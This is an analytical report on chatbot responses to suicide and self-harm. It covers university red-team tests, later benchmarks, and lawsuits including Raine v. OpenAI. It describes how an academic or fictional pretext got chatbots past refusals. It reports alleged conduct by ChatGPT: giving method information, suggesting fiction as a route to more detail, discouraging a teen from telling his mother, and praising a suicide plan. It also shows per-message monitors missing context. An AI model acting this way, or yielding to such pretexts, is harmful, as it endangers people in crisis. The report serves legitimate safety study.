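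In the two failures on suicide, paid ChatGPT and Perplexity gave methods and tailored information about lethality to a body weight. ChatGPT also compared methods by how easy they were to obtain. A practising doctor reviewed the claims and calculations and confirmed that they could lead to a death. The chatbots presented this information as academic, whereas ChatGPT had presented the toxic amounts it gave Bridget as a warning to prevent harm.

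ChatGPT-4o gave method information on the paid plan but not on the free one. This could reflect a real difference between the products, especially as the free account switched to another ChatGPT model after reaching its usage limit. It could also be chance, because chatbots can answer the same message differently on different occasions. The paper reports one outcome for each system and script and doesn't state how many times the researchers ran them, so a system that passed might fail on another attempt. The failures in the table are therefore stronger evidence than the passes, since one failure is enough to show that a system can produce such an answer.

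Like Bridget's test, this one can't show how often real conversations lead to unsafe replies, especially as the researchers had refined the script until it produced them. But the messages were short and took no technical skill to write, and a distressed person who keeps asking could end up writing similar ones.

### An intent that the user never withdrew

Each script opened with a first-person question about how to carry out suicide or self-harm, rather than a declaration such as "I want to die". Schoene and Canca treat the question as a disclosure of intent. It is slightly weaker evidence of intent than an explicit statement, but the chatbots also treated it as a sign of danger, since their first replies steered the tester towards self-care and help. Schoene and Canca consider this first reply correct.

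The tester then added an academic purpose to the same request without retracting or explaining away her first message, and several systems wrongly behaved as if that message no longer counted. The academic purpose did not contradict the intent in her first message, since a student who is writing about suicide may also want to die.

Schoene and Canca suggest that the model may have lost track of the first message, though they think this unlikely because the rest of the conversation showed that it could remember what the tester had said. They also suggest that it may have given the academic purpose more weight than the earlier intent. A third possibility is that a separate safety filter judged each message largely on its own, and so could have missed the connection even if the model remembered everything. The researchers could not check because the systems were proprietary. In some other models,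 benign assumptions about the user appear in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers.

An academic claim gives some information about the user. Suppose that after the first message there is a 50% chance that the user wants to die. Suppose also that, after a refusal, nine in ten genuine students would say their question was academic, and three in ten people in crisis would say the same to get an answer. The explanation would then lower the chance that the user wants to die to 25%.

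These numbers are invented, but they are quite favorable to the chatbot. If there is a 25% chance that the user wants to die, giving method information helps on balance only if it benefits a genuine student more than a third as much as it harms someone who wants to die. A better essay isn't worth that much. The claim of an academic purpose is also weaker evidence after a refusal, because a person in crisis has then learned that they need to give a different reason.

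In the suicide test, the paid version of ChatGPT refused a second time when the tester came close to asking for a recommendation. The tester repeated that the purpose was academic, and ChatGPT resumed answering. By then the conversation included a request for a way to die with no stated academic purpose, two refusals and a series of increasingly practical questions. A supervisor who saw a human researcher do this would have stopped to ask if the researcher was all right.

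### Method information inside a lesson

The replies about self-harm from the paid version of ChatGPT looked like health education. They used short personal stories to illustrate why people injure themselves, explained what the behaviour does for them, distinguished self-harm from behaviour within a normal range and discussed treatment. As the tester asked for more, the replies also included specific details of methods.

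The reply included method details in the examples that illustrated its lesson. This made its protective content harder to separate from the method information than a warning added at the end would be. A moderator skimming the reply for signs of trouble would find an explanation of why people self-harm and how clinicians treat it.

Perplexity attached references, which also made its answers look scholarly. In the suicide test, it described earlier deaths, contrary to safe messaging guidance. The references may well have been accurate, but accuracy doesn't protect someone who intends to use the information.

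A better check on an educational answer is whether the lesson needs the detail. A student can learn why people self-harm and what treatment involves without a description of how anyone did it. In Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions*, Canca notes that some of the calculations would be unnecessary even for research, because they converted lethal amounts into a form that is easier to act on. According to the same article, the chatbots kept saying they were glad the conversation was for academic purposes. They kept using the academic label after the content no longer served any academic need.

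Some replies in the test showed that a chatbot can help a student without giving methods. Claude kept to general academic information and sources of help. On the suicide script, Gemini briefly accepted the hypothetical and then turned to how ethics, history and the social sciences study suicide. A real student could have used that answer, and it contained no method information that someone in crisis could act on.

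### How hard a safeguard should be to switch off

Schoene and Canca propose that chatbots should always activate "child-proof" safety protocols when a user discloses certain kinds of imminent, high-risk intent, including suicide, self-harm, partner violence, mass shootings and explosives. Developers would need to agree on which statements trigger the protocols, and getting around them should take far more work than giving a new reason for the request. The researchers leave open what, if anything, should lift the protocols, which matters more for chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

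The researchers also argue that because suicidal and self-harming impulses can pass, an obstacle that only slows someone down may still help. Canca told the university that there is merit in delaying the information, even though people can find it elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that refusals are pointless, but the tests didn't measure how long a chatbot's refusal delays anyone.

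The researchers acknowledge that anyone who means harm could get around their proposal by hiding that intent and claiming a harmless purpose from the start. Preventing this would mean withholding the information from everyone, which they argue would inevitably conflict with many legitimate uses. They don't list those uses, but a clinician preparing a risk assessment, a researcher or a parent worried about what a child has taken might need the information. They doubt that current technology can make one general-purpose chatbot safe for children and people with mental illness, resistant to malicious users and useful to everyone else. One of their suggestions is to check credentials and give different users access to different functions.

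These drawbacks apply mostly to the general restriction. A block that follows a disclosure would spare most clinicians and worried relatives, who will never tell a chatbot that they want to die. It would still wrongly block some people, such as a nurse who pastes in a patient's words, or someone who shares an account with a person who made a disclosure. It might also block someone who was suicidal last year and is now studying psychology.

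The block can also be narrow, covering only method information and leaving the chatbot free to discuss the person's feelings, their essay and where to get help. A nurse who is wrongly blocked has to use a clinical reference work, which she should probably do anyway. A parent whose child may have swallowed something needs a poisons service or an ambulance rather than a number from a chatbot. The case for credentials is stronger for professionals who regularly need detailed answers, but a credential doesn't show how someone feels when they ask, and doctors die by suicide too.

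### What the companies said

Schoene and Canca sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic before publication and withheld the prompts for their strongest attacks. The paper records that the companies acknowledged receipt. According to Northeastern's article, the acknowledgements were automated, and no company followed up after several attempts to reach them.

The companies changed their products over the following year, but no public evidence links a particular change to this paper. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, faced lawsuits over users' deaths and updated its handling of distress that October. Any of these, or ordinary improvement from one model to the next, could explain better answers on suicide.

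### A year later

By January 2026 the two scripts had largely stopped working. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran them on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 in *Beyond Simulations*, and the models passed nearly 100% of the time. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. They had no commercial reason to make Ash's competitors look good, so this finding is more credible than their comparisons in Ash's favour. The pass rate may still overstate how safe the models are, because developers can train against a script once it is public.

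The team also ran the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts, first as written and then with a claim that the request was for a presentation. The table shows the share of harmful replies without the claim and then with it.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% → 13% | 18% → 34% | 31% → 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% → 54% | 58% → 83% | 54% → 69% |
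| GPT-5.2 | 29% → 23% | 54% → 52% | 45% → 43% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% → 30% | 35% → 80% | 4% → 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% → 11% | 40% → 54% | 20% → 36% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% → 58% | 38% → 91% | 25% → 78% |
| Ash | 0.4% → 10% | 8% → 18% | 10% → 9% |

Claiming a harmless purpose still led most of these models to give more harmful replies, and for several of them the effect was largest for eating disorders and substance abuse. Even Ash, a product built for mental health, gave far more harmful replies about suicide and self-harm when the prompt included the claim. GPT-5.2 was the exception, giving slightly fewer harmful replies in all three categories. As in the watchdog's own results, not every harmful reply contains method information.

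The near-perfect scores on the Northeastern scripts are compatible with the much worse scores in this table, because the user states a harmful intent at the start of the scripts but not in most of the watchdog's prompts. Newer models may have learned to keep taking a stated intent into account while still accepting a claimed harmless purpose when the user hasn't stated a harmful intent, which is the gap that Schoene and Canca predicted. This explanation is only plausible, because the two sets of prompts also differ in length, subject and scoring.

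In June 2026, the Northeastern team published a follow-up, *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!* (Schoene, Canca and colleagues), which tested safeguards for 16 psychiatric conditions against four kinds of adversarial prompting. The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates were as high as 100%. The result for depression is odd, since suicidal thoughts are one of its diagnostic symptoms.

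The paper's abstract refers to six models, whereas Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes eight chatbots and hundreds of conversations. The chatbots gave information about amounts of illegal drugs, ways to avoid eating and ways to hide postpartum depression from doctors, sometimes to a fictional user who was a minor. Claude was the safest overall. Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model, but the newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81%.

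The article doesn't explain what that 81% is a percentage of. It could mean that each chatbot failed on 13 of 16 conditions, which rounds to 81%. Three chatbots are also more likely to get exactly the same score on a scale that coarse. Failing on 13 of 16 conditions would be different from, and less alarming than, giving harmful answers four times out of five.

Hiding the user's intent made failure more likely across all the chatbots. Canca said that some models were much more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which are more dangerous. Safeguards that vary by condition are also a problem for suicide prevention, because a lethal amount is method information even when the question is about drug use. Schoene asked why companies that had built protections for suicide had not extended them to other conditions. The companies did not answer her team's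 messages or reply to the university before publication, and the article quotes only general statements they had made elsewhere.

Other evidence supports an improvement on suicide. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how five models respond to mental health crises, found that a compact version of GPT-5 was significantly safer than a compact version of GPT-4o. Common Sense Media also noted the improvement on suicide, but saw the same imbalance as the Northeastern team. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes the group's finding that chatbots still failed systematically on eating disorders, mania, psychosis and other conditions.

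The improvement may be less complete than the Northeastern abstract suggests. Three days after it appeared, McGill University researchers Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) published the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*. They report 420 attempts to draw harmful content from chatbots over several messages, of which 145 (35%) fully succeeded. The success rate ranged from 2% for Anthropic's model to 67% for Gemini's web version. These figures combine six categories of harm, so they don't show how often attempts involving self-harm succeeded.

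Several consumer products in the audit gave self-harm content that a person could have used. Gemini's app did so in a case about a fictional 14-year-old. Fiction may therefore still get past safeguards that now hold when a user states an intent and then gives an academic excuse, though one example can't establish this. Fiction is also at issue in the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*.

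## Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices. That August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their *Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI sold a defective product that led to their son's death. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, added the allegation that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its written rules on self-harm. Their side's *News Alert* (2025) describes this as a shift from alleging reckless indifference to alleging intentional misconduct.

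Unlike the invented users in the watchdog and university tests, Adam was a real person, and he told ChatGPT many times that he wanted to die. He used GPT-4o, the same version that the watchdog tested. The evidence from his case is weaker in one respect, because a tester can publish a whole script, while the public knows Adam's conversations mainly through passages that his parents' lawyers chose. The parents' account is an allegation, and OpenAI disputes the picture it gives.

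### From schoolwork to questions about methods

In September 2024, Adam was asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and later about university admissions and California's rules for young drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he was lonely and anxious and felt no happiness, and that his dog and grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked if he wanted to explore his feelings further. The Raines object that it did not suggest he see a mental health professional at that point.

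In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". A therapist might say something similar, but would then ask how close the person was to acting on the thought. The reply, as the lawyers quote it, contains no such question. Matthew Raine later told Congress that a homework helper had turned into a confidant and then a "suicide coach" (Fortune, 2025).

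The Raines say that by January 2025 Adam was asking ChatGPT about suicide methods. They allege that it repeatedly answered in detail, sometimes added crisis resources, and then answered his next, more probing question. The answers allegedly covered several methods and included calculations of amounts, comparisons of survival rates, and explanations of what happens in the body.

On 10 March he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and it told him that he was describing suicidal ideation. When he added that he had made preparations many times, it responded well, calling this active ideation and telling him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. In other messages he wrote that he was going to kill himself that night. The Raines allege that each time, ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help and then continued the conversation.

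Schoene and Canca had to treat their tester's opening question as a disclosure of intent. Adam's statements were explicit, and ChatGPT had described him as suicidal before it gave its most detailed answers in the case.

### The suggestion of a fictional purpose

On 21 March, Adam asked a general question about one method. ChatGPT allegedly listed the options, assessed how effective they were and added another list he had not asked for. It then told him that if he was asking as a writer, it could help him make the account accurate and realistic, and that if he was asking for personal reasons, it was there for that too.

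He replied with a more specific, practical question. This time ChatGPT resisted and gave him crisis resources. He then said the question was for fiction. ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and confirmed what he had asked. According to the Raines, it then listed what he would need and explained the steps. Early the next morning he told ChatGPT he had attempted suicide, and his parents allege he had followed those instructions.

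On this account, Adam had just learned from ChatGPT that a fictional purpose would bring more help, and he used it to get past a refusal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tester, by contrast, had to think of the presentation excuse herself. ChatGPT had already given Adam a good deal of method information before anyone mentioned writing.

ChatGPT offered realistic detail if he gave one explanation and support if he gave the other, so anyone who wanted the detail knew what to say. On a more charitable reading, it was trying to find out why he wanted to know, as a teacher or clinician would. But someone assessing danger shouldn't reveal which answer will get the information. Asking "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" doesn't offer the person anything for answering falsely.

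The chatbot's suggestion also made the explanation nearly useless as evidence. Once the chatbot has told both real writers and people in crisis that claiming to be writing fiction will help them, both groups have a reason to make the claim. If nine in ten of each group then make it, the claim should not change the estimate of risk. In Adam's case, that estimate should have been very high, because he had described his repeated preparations eleven days earlier.

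The Raines' lawyers argue that the reply taught Adam how to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. That may go too far, because he could have thought of using fiction on his own, or mentioned a story in an earlier, unpublished message. The quoted passage supports a narrower claim, that ChatGPT recognised he might be asking for himself and, in the same reply, offered fiction as a way to get more detail.

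### Feedback on making something "safer"

In the early hours of 11 April, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of something he had prepared and asked whether it was good. ChatGPT praised it and offered to help him make a "safer" version. He asked whether it could kill a person. ChatGPT gave him a technical assessment, including which part was most likely to fail, and offered to talk about whatever was behind his curiosity.

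Adam had asked only whether his preparation was good, and ChatGPT introduced the language of safety. Engineers call equipment safer when it is less likely to fail, but here a failure might have saved his life, so a safer version in that sense would have been more dangerous to him. A warning about a lethal amount at least protects readers who want to live, whereas ChatGPT's offer protected nobody and shared only the language of safety with harm reduction.

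A plausible explanation is that the model treated the photograph as a practical problem and used the usual vocabulary for one. If so, the word was incidental and not a reason for answering. The effect on a reader could still be the same, because a person about to do something irreversible hears an offer of technical help as ordinary and responsible.

When Adam then said plainly what he had in mind, ChatGPT told him that it knew what he was asking and would not look away. It confirmed again that his preparation could work. The same reply mentioned the date in August when he had said he planned to die, so it is hard to explain the reply as a model losing track of an earlier message, a possibility Schoene and Canca considered for the models in their test. The date may have made the danger look distant, but a photograph of preparations is a reason to think the plan has moved forward.

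### A visible injury, and reasons to keep it private

On 24 March, Adam told ChatGPT about another attempt. He sent a photograph of the injury it had left and asked whether anyone would notice. ChatGPT said that people might, and suggested a way to make the injury less visible if he was trying not to draw attention.

Advice on hiding an injury is method information because it removes a chance for someone to step in. Adam asked whether the injury was visible. ChatGPT was the first to bring up hiding it, and it attributed to him a wish for privacy that he had not expressed. In the watchdog's test, ChatGPT similarly recast a girl's request to hide her eating habits as a wish for privacy. Adam's next message suggests that he had asked because he wanted someone to notice. He wrote that he had leaned towards his mother on purpose so that she would see the mark, and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT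 sympathised at length and told him that he was not invisible to it.

The warmth of these replies gave Adam a reason to keep confiding in ChatGPT. He had described it as the only one who knew about his attempts, and it had thanked him for his trust. On 27 March, after another attempt, he described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and proposed to "make this space the first place where someone actually sees you". It offered to think through whom he might safely tell, or to keep it between the two of them.

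ChatGPT introduced both the advice to keep quiet and the reason for it, which was that Adam could be seen and understood in the chat first. The usual argument for keeping a suicidal person's trust is that it can lead them to other help. Adam was indirectly proposing to get that help, and ChatGPT offered itself instead. A good listener might also have told him not to leave the evidence out, but would have urged him to tell a parent that night. The lawyers' quotation omits words directly after ChatGPT's request. Those words could soften the request, but they would have to be very different in spirit from the surrounding text to reverse it.

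Other replies were closer to what a crisis service would want. After the attempt on 27 March, ChatGPT warned Adam that he could be in serious danger even though he felt fine, and suggested medical attention. On 4 April, after another injury, it gave him first aid advice. But when Adam played down that injury, ChatGPT began discussing his depression instead of insisting on emergency help.

The Raines allege that two days later, ChatGPT discussed with him how different deaths look and praised his plan in literary terms. Samaritans and WHO warn journalists against romanticising suicide, and these messages romanticised it to someone who had described four attempts in roughly the previous two weeks. ChatGPT also offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

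### What the monitoring had flagged

OpenAI runs software that scores messages and images for signs of self-harm and other sensitive content. The Raines allege that the software recorded Adam's decline as it happened and that nobody acted. Their lawyers give these figures for his account.

| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm content | 377 |
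| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Self-harm score of his last photograph | 0% |

The lawyers also count 42 discussions of the method he later used. They add that ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations, held his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

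The comparison between 213 and 1,275 is weak evidence that ChatGPT pressed the subject on him, although it has attracted attention for seeming to show this. A chatbot's replies are usually much longer than the messages they answer. A reply that gives a suicide helpline may also contain the word "suicide", so some unknown part of the 1,275 consists of attempts to get him help.

The 23 messages flagged with more than 90% confidence are stronger evidence. A company can reasonably decline to act on one uncertain flag, since people discuss song lyrics, news stories and dark jokes. It is harder to justify not acting on 23 high-confidence flags on one 16-year-old's account, where a human reviewer would have needed only a few minutes to see the pattern. If Adam was sending 300 messages a day in April, as the Raines allege, 20 flags a week were still only about 1% of his messages, so a system that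 looked only at averages could have missed him.

The software scored the last photograph 0% for self-harm, apparently because it assessed the picture without the preceding months of conversation. A filter that scores each item alone can miss a danger that is obvious from the rest of the conversation. This is also one possible explanation for the results at Northeastern.

It is less clear who produced the figures, and when. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked all this in real time. They also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which implies that no such analysis took place. Anyone with the chat logs could count words or run the logs through moderation software afterwards, so only OpenAI's internal records can settle the question. If its staff could see the scores in March 2025, the company ignored a warning, but any scores the lawyers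 generated later show what it could have known.

The lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books and once refused Adam a picture of a public figure. The Raines want the court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reports. Ending such conversations automatically would have prevented the exchange of 21 March, but it would also have cut off a boy who had told nobody else about his attempts. Withholding the method information while continuing to talk, and alerting someone who could reach him, would have addressed the same danger without leaving him alone.

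### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint on 25 November 2025. The company called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal (2025). It gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

One of OpenAI's defenses is that Adam misused the product. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* quotes the company as blaming "unauthorised", "unforeseeable" and "improper" use, among other kinds. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI accuses him of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT while under 18 without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argue he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings.

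The published messages support this in part. On 21 March, Adam got past a refusal by giving a false purpose, but ChatGPT had suggested that purpose, and in many other messages he disguised nothing. OpenAI had also written instructions for how its models should talk to suicidal users, which makes such use hard to call unforeseeable. Whether a breach of the terms reduces the company's liability is for the court to decide, but a clause in the terms of use does not protect a 16-year-old in crisis. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

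OpenAI also relies on ChatGPT's referrals, saying it directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* reports 74 warnings, citing a Washington Post analysis of account data that the family's lawyers supplied. Both counts may be right, since advice to talk to a friend is not necessarily a warning against suicide. Matthew Raine repeatedly saw helpline messages when he read the chats, according to the Oman Observer.

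The Raines' lawyers maintain that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. This is compatible with either count of referrals, since Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and 100 referrals would match fewer than half of his mentions and 74 about a third. The comparison is rough because one message can contain several mentions. A fair account of ChatGPT's behaviour has to include the referrals, but they don't cancel the method information that came with or after them. Each referral also suggests that the model had detected signs of danger, which makes the detailed answers harder to excuse.

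The two sides agree on part of Adam's history. OpenAI says his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and his parents' lawyers quote a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. According to Thubron, OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had increased the dose of a medication and that it had made him suicidal. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI says he described them as ignoring him.

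All of this bears on why he died, but it does little to defend the replies, because a long history of suicidal thoughts makes giving someone method information more dangerous. If he told ChatGPT that people had ignored his appeals for help, that could explain why it was cautious about sending him back to his mother, but it could equally have led ChatGPT to urge him to seek help from someone new.

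### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's remaining objection, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), is that the Raines' original complaint included selected portions of the chats that "require more context". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a 17 December update, it wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on the rest. Later that month, the Washington Post reported that the full conversations were still not public (quoted in Currier, 2025).

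The amended complaint's main account of the last conversation stops after ChatGPT tells Adam that he is tired of being strong. In a later argument about the company's rules, the lawyers quote more of the same reply, in which ChatGPT asks him to talk "before you lean into anything final". A reader who saw only the main account would not know that the reply included an attempt to delay him.

The lawyers are also inconsistent about dates. They place the offer to help with a letter five days before his death in one passage and on 10 April, the day before, in another. In a message to ChatGPT after his attempt of 22 March, Adam referred to something it had told him about that attempt, but the quoted exchange does not include it. These gaps make the extracts an unreliable guide to the order and balance of the conversations, though none of them suggests that anyone invented a message.

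In its public statement, OpenAI objects that the quotations lack context but does not call them false, so an outsider can put some trust in their wording. More context would not change the answers ChatGPT gave, though it could show that ChatGPT refused more often and was kinder than the quotations suggest, that Adam was more evasive, or that he brought up fiction first.

Without the full transcripts, people outside the case have to rely on each side's selection of the evidence. They can't work out how often ChatGPT refused, how often a refusal held, or how many detailed answers came without a warning, so they can't tell whether the exchange of 21 March was typical or the worst of thousands. They also can't verify what OpenAI says about Adam's medication or his appeals to other people, because that evidence is sealed too.

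### The model's behaviour and the cause of death

If the quotations are accurate, GPT-4o gave method information to a 16-year-old after he had repeatedly said he intended to die, suggested a purpose that would get him more detail, and discouraged him from letting someone find out. This behavior would be serious even if Adam had lived.

The claim that ChatGPT caused Adam's death is a separate one. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's side, Edelson promises to show a jury that Adam would be alive if not for the decisions of OpenAI and Altman. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated the case with twelve others in January 2026, before any jury had heard it.

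The timing supports the Raines' case. Adam made an attempt within hours of receiving instructions, which they allege it closely matched. He died within hours of receiving technical feedback, by a method he and ChatGPT had discussed for weeks. The circumstances OpenAI cites point to other causes. So does the Raines' own account, in which Adam told ChatGPT on 10 March, before the detailed instructions of 21 March, that he had already made preparations many times. He had settled on a method by then, although he may have learned about it from ChatGPT.

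A history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed to the death. Someone can be at risk for years and survive until they learn a method or lose their hesitation. OpenAI's pleading allows for more than one cause, since the company argues that misuse "caused or contributed to" the harm "in whole or in part".

Whether Adam could have survived depends partly on what ChatGPT's conduct is compared with. If he had never used a chatbot, he might have confided in a person, or in nobody. If ChatGPT had talked with him in the same way but withheld all method information, he might have looked for it elsewhere, which would have taken longer and perhaps turned up less. If it had alerted his parents in March, they would have had a chance to act after the first attempt described in the complaint. This last comparison makes the strongest case that he could have survived, and it concerns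 what OpenAI failed to do rather than anything ChatGPT told him. The full transcripts would establish the order of events, but they can't show what Adam would have done if the replies had been different.

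## Later lawsuits and where they stand

On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after the Raines sued, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joshua Enneking, 26; and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The other three come from people who survived delusions or breakdowns. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which filed the suits with Tech Justice Law Project, published a summary of each. Unless another source is named, the conversations described below come from those summaries, which give only the plaintiffs' side. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*).

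The lawyers say ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" in some of these cases. The label covers very different kinds of alleged conduct, and at least one of the four deaths did not involve method information.

### Four deaths

Amaurie Lacey first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then confided in it about depression and suicidal thoughts. He opened four chats on 1 June 2025 and died that night. In the last chat, he asked how to kill himself by a particular method and asked a practical question about preparing for it. ChatGPT did not give instructions at first. After he gave an everyday purpose unrelated to suicide, it thanked him for clarifying and explained the steps.

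Amaurie, like the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tester, gave ChatGPT a reason for his request. She gave an academic reason for discussing self-harm, whereas he described a chore that had nothing to do with it. The chore could explain his practical question, but ChatGPT could accept that explanation only by disregarding the question before it, in which he had asked how to kill himself.

He also asked how long a person can survive in certain conditions. Neither he nor ChatGPT gave a reason for the question. Given how the conversation had begun, it was a request for a lethal threshold, though on its own it could pass for biology homework. ChatGPT answered in detail and only then invited him to say if he had a specific situation in mind. Asking why someone wants to know is sensible, but it protects them only if it comes before the answer. He replied by naming the method again. The lawyers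 say no alert followed, though their summary omits ChatGPT's next reply.

The lawyers' descriptions of the practical advice don't quite match. Their summary describes ordinary instructions that fit the purpose Amaurie gave. The complaint, as Ortutay quotes it, alleges that ChatGPT advised him on the most effective way to prepare, and Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* calls the instructions "lethal". If ChatGPT gave only the ordinary instructions, it was misled by a false explanation. Advice on what would work best for a suicide would be much worse. The surviving chat should show which kind of advice ChatGPT gave, but Amaurie had deleted most of his other chats, so it may be hard to tell how plainly he had stated his intent before that day.

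The lawsuit over Zane Shamblin's death is mainly about encouragement. Shamblin was a graduate student who had started using ChatGPT as a study aid. On the night of 24 July 2025, he talked to it for about four hours before he died. ChatGPT allegedly praised his goodbye note, counted down with him, told him it loved him and, after his final message, told him he had done well. None of this is method information, and ChatGPT offered no safety rationale for it. The lawyers say that ChatGPT romanticised his despair instead of urging him to seek help, although its affectionate messages might resemble an attempt to keep a suicidal person talking.

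Tech Justice Law adds that ChatGPT gave Zane "detailed instructions" as well as encouragement, but doesn't say what the instructions covered. His case may include method information, but the public description is too vague to classify it. The conversation fills 69 pages, so the court will have more than a summary to work from. ChatGPT titled the conversation "Casual Conversation" and Amaurie's last chat "Joking and Support", so a parent who saw only the titles would have had no reason to worry.

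The allegation about method information is much clearer in Joshua Enneking's suit. He had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. In his final weeks, it allegedly gave him detailed instructions on obtaining and using the means to kill himself, and assured him that his conversations would not come up when he obtained the means. The lawyers say ChatGPT simply answered his questions, and they don't mention either side citing research, a story or any other purpose.

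Joshua also asked what would lead OpenAI's human reviewers to report a chat. ChatGPT told him that such reports were rare and described the kind of disclosure that usually led to one. The lawyers allege that he then made that kind of disclosure, hoping someone would come. On 3 August, in the hours before his death, he described his preparations to ChatGPT step by step and waited, but nobody came.

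That answer about reporting isn't method information, but like a lethal threshold, it can be used for safety or for harm. It can show a person what to say to be rescued or what to leave out to avoid rescue. It may also have been wrong, because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its maker's procedures. In one of the survivors' suits, ChatGPT allegedly told Allan Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI's staff about his case, which it had no way to do. A better reply to Joshua would have asked if he wanted someone to come and told him how to get emergency help without relying on a reviewer.

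The lawyers' summary of Joe Ceccanti's suit mentions no method information. He used ChatGPT to plan a nature sanctuary with his wife. The chatbot took on the persona of a sentient being, praised his theories about time and space, and reinforced delusions that isolated him. He stopped using it and went into hospital after a breakdown, but later returned to it and abandoned therapy. A friend helped him stop again. He died soon after that. A behavioural health centre had evaluated him and released him within hours. ChatGPT may well have made his illness worse, but his case concerns delusion, so it isn't an example of dangerous information given in the name of safety.

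### Sam Nelson and advice on doses

Sam Nelson, whose death became public in January 2026, died of an accidental drug overdose, not suicide. He had asked ChatGPT about doses, and it allegedly gave its advice as harm reduction. His family appears to have sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) links to an earlier suit called *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, and Turner-Scott is his mother's surname. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* also mentions a suit over an overdose but does not name the person who died.

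On these allegations, the case closely fits the rationale for harm reduction. Nelson wanted to take a drug and live, which is the situation harm reduction was designed for, and he was not giving a false purpose to hide a wish to die. He would have understood a limit on the amount as a dose to stay under.

The inequality used earlier for lethal amounts would seem to favour answering him. The probability that he wanted to die, *p*, was close to zero, so a figure should have helped if it prevented any harm at all. But *b*, the harm the figure prevents, can be negative. A figure may be wrong for someone's body or for what else they have taken. It may also make a drug seem manageable to someone who would otherwise have avoided it or taken less.

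A worker at a drug service can check for such problems, but ChatGPT had only what Nelson typed. Better detection of suicidal intent would not have helped him, because he had none. Safeguards on drug use were among the weakest that Schoene and colleagues found in their 2026 tests. The overdose alone doesn't prove that the advice caused it, since he might have taken more than ChatGPT suggested, or taken the drugs whatever it replied.

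### What the families claim

The families make nearly the same claims in all four suits. They claim strict product liability for dangerous design and failure to warn. Strict liability makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The families also claim negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care, along with unfair business practices and wrongful death.

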